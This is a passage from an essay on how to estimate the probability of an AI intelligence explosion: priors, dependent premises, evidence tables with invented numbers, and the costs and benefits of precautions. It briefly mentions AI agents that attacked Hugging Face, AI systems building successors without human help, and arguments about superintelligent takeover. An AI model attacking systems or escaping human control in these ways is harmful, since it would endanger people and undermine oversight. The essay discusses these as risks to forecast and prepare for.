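| 5% | 1 to 19 | 34% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | 5% | 2% |

Discounting for a shared source divides the odds by 2.5, while using the lower prior divides them by ten. Two people who start with these two priors could therefore agree about every piece of evidence and still end up at 34% and 5%.

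The prior must also exclude any evidence that the calculation uses later. Someone who chose 5% because of the AI news of 2026 can't update on the same news again. Davidson avoided this problem by imagining a forecaster who had spent the years since 1956 in isolation.

### Counting premises and routes

Five premises with a 50% chance each have only about a 3% chance of all being true if they are independent, but premises often depend on one another. The probabilities to multiply are the ones each premise would have if all the earlier premises were true. If AI systems had already matched the best human researchers, and improvements had stayed easy to find until then, the next improvements would be more likely to be within reach too. With probabilities of 50%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%, the chance that all five premises are true would be about 20%. Dependence can also lower that chance, because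 early success might frighten governments into stopping the research.

Davidson tried treating AGI as several separate goals that researchers must all achieve. This greatly lowered his probability of AGI in the first decades of research, but it hardly changed his forecast for 2036, because researchers might already have achieved some of the goals by 2020.

The opposite error is to treat one detailed scenario as the only route. A vivid scenario can make an outcome feel likely, even though each added detail is one more thing that might not happen. Thorstad similarly complains that Bostrom reads too much into plausible scenarios. In one of them, engineers who have emulated a brain quickly simplify the model to make it run faster, or emulate other people. Thorstad agrees that this could happen but sees no reason to expect large or lasting gains.

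Sceptics who refute one scenario and think they have refuted the whole claim are treating that scenario as the only route. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* discusses AI 2040, a sequel to *AI 2027* in which the economy grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037. The newsletter suggests that if such a scenario depends on one absurd premise, we might reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. That is fair if the verdict applies only to the scenario, and the newsletter still expects that superintelligence could come soon. Suppose someone gives an explosion a 12% chance, with this scenario accounting for 2 of those 12 percentage points. Ruling the scenario out completely lowers their credence only to about 10%.

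### Writing down what would change the number

A probability estimate is more useful if the person making it says in advance what would raise or lower it. Someone whose estimate is 17% might write the following table, again with invented probabilities.

| Observation by the end of 2028 | Probability if an explosion begins by 2045 | Probability if it doesn't | Credence if observed | Credence if not |
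|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors find that progress has doubled at a second company. | 70% | 35% | 30% | 9% |
| An AI system builds a successor without human help, and it beats one built by people with the same computing power. | 40% | 5% | 63% | 12% |
| Software efficiency grows less than half as fast as in 2026. | 15% | 45% | 7% | 25% |

The last column makes it hard to count only the favourable evidence. Anyone who would raise their credence if auditors found a doubling has to lower it if the auditors look and find none.

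The successor test would also help with a current disagreement. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in the newsletter Noahpinion, expects AI research to follow the pattern of mathematics, where models improved very quickly because computers could check their answers. Naam thinks the feedback loop is still far too weak and wants better data. Each could say now how a pass or a failure would change his forecast.

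World output would be a slow indicator. If Hanson's model is right, a new mode of growth should first appear as a small part of the economy that keeps growing at the new speed, well before it affects the total. Many small industries grow fast for a few years, so the likelihood ratio would be low until one had kept growing that fast for much longer than usual.

Writing expectations down also shows when news should not change a forecast. After METR's report on Anthropic, several forecasters moved their dates for superintelligence earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi asked what they had expected to read in it, since the companies had already described how fast they were moving. The report should hardly have changed the minds of forecasters who believed the companies, but anyone who had discounted the companies' statements as self-interested had good reason to respond more strongly to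 an outsider's report.

### What follows from a low credence

Thorstad draws practical conclusions from his scepticism. People who expect a singularity soon might pay to have their brains preserved, and some might even do it while still alive, although the procedure would kill them. The longer the wait, the more likely the preservation is to fail or the company to go out of business, so a low credence in a singularity soon makes this a bad bet. He also discusses windfall clauses, which would oblige AI companies to share extreme profits. He thinks these clauses remain important without a singularity but become less urgent.

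He mainly disputes the argument that a superintelligence could quickly take over the world. Without an explosion, rivals would have time to compete and people would have time to respond. The systems would also be less powerful, so anyone who claims they could destroy humanity has to explain how, given that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon probably would not. If the danger is distant, safety research may be out of date before anyone needs it, as research on older rule-based systems would be for neural networks. Later generations may be richer and better informed, so it could make sense to leave the work to them.

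The case for preparing anyway is the same as for insurance. A precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss the precaution would prevent, is greater than its cost. If a reporting rule costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth adopting at any probability above 1%. A long pause that costs a tenth of that loss is worth it only above 10%. Everyone in the odds table should support the reporting rule, including the person at 2%, but they would disagree about the pause. Common Dreams reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has demanded a ban on superintelligence, which would cost even more than a pause.

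Thorstad's conclusions are therefore stronger for expensive or irreversible steps than for cheap ones. His suggestion of leaving the work to later generations also depends on decades of warning. A 5% credence that an intelligence explosion will begin within ten years is low, but it would be a poor reason to wait thirty years.

This calculation is easy to abuse. If the imagined loss is large enough, even a tiny probability seems to justify any sacrifice. The estimate of how much loss a measure would prevent is often as speculative as the probability, and some measures could do harm, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead. The argument is strongest for precautions that have known downsides and would also be useful in other circumstances.

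### What does not depend on an explosion

In November 2026 Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, argued that the debate about an intelligence explosion may not matter much. He thinks that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also expects research on making AI safe to fall behind as soon as the explosion starts.

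This part of Smith's argument is too fatalistic. Chalmers thought a decision to stop was one of the most likely things to prevent superintelligence, and Smith gives little reason to rule it out beyond competition between countries and companies. If an intelligence explosion would otherwise come in 2028, delaying it until 2030 would more than double the time to prepare. Smith assumes the extra time wouldn't help, but that is uncertain.

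Smith's other argument is better. In about three years, AI went from failing at sums with four-digit numbers to tackling famous unsolved problems, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. He expects that at the present pace, even without one, AI will surpass people in most fields within fairly few years. The effects could still be sudden, because companies tend to adopt a technology once it is good enough to pay for itself, so productivity in an industry can jump even while the technology improves smoothly. Smith cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines that found this pattern.

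If he is right, many decisions don't have to wait for agreement about recursive self-improvement. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without an intelligence explosion, and better security would have been worth having regardless. The same is true of help for workers who lose their jobs and checks on companies that gain too much power. Garton Ash says he has no idea how likely extinction is but puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90%. His figure is a guess, but a government could prepare for cyberattacks on hospitals and power grids without settling whether it is right. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 5–10%. That estimate doesn't depend on an explosion either, because the researchers were asked only about the outcome.

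Other decisions do depend on how likely a singularity is. A rule that slows only automated AI research has little point if such research cannot speed itself up, but it may be the most important rule of all if it can. For such cases, Zvi advises making plans that work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Someone who stops saving for retirement because they expect the singularity next year has a plan that works only if it happens.
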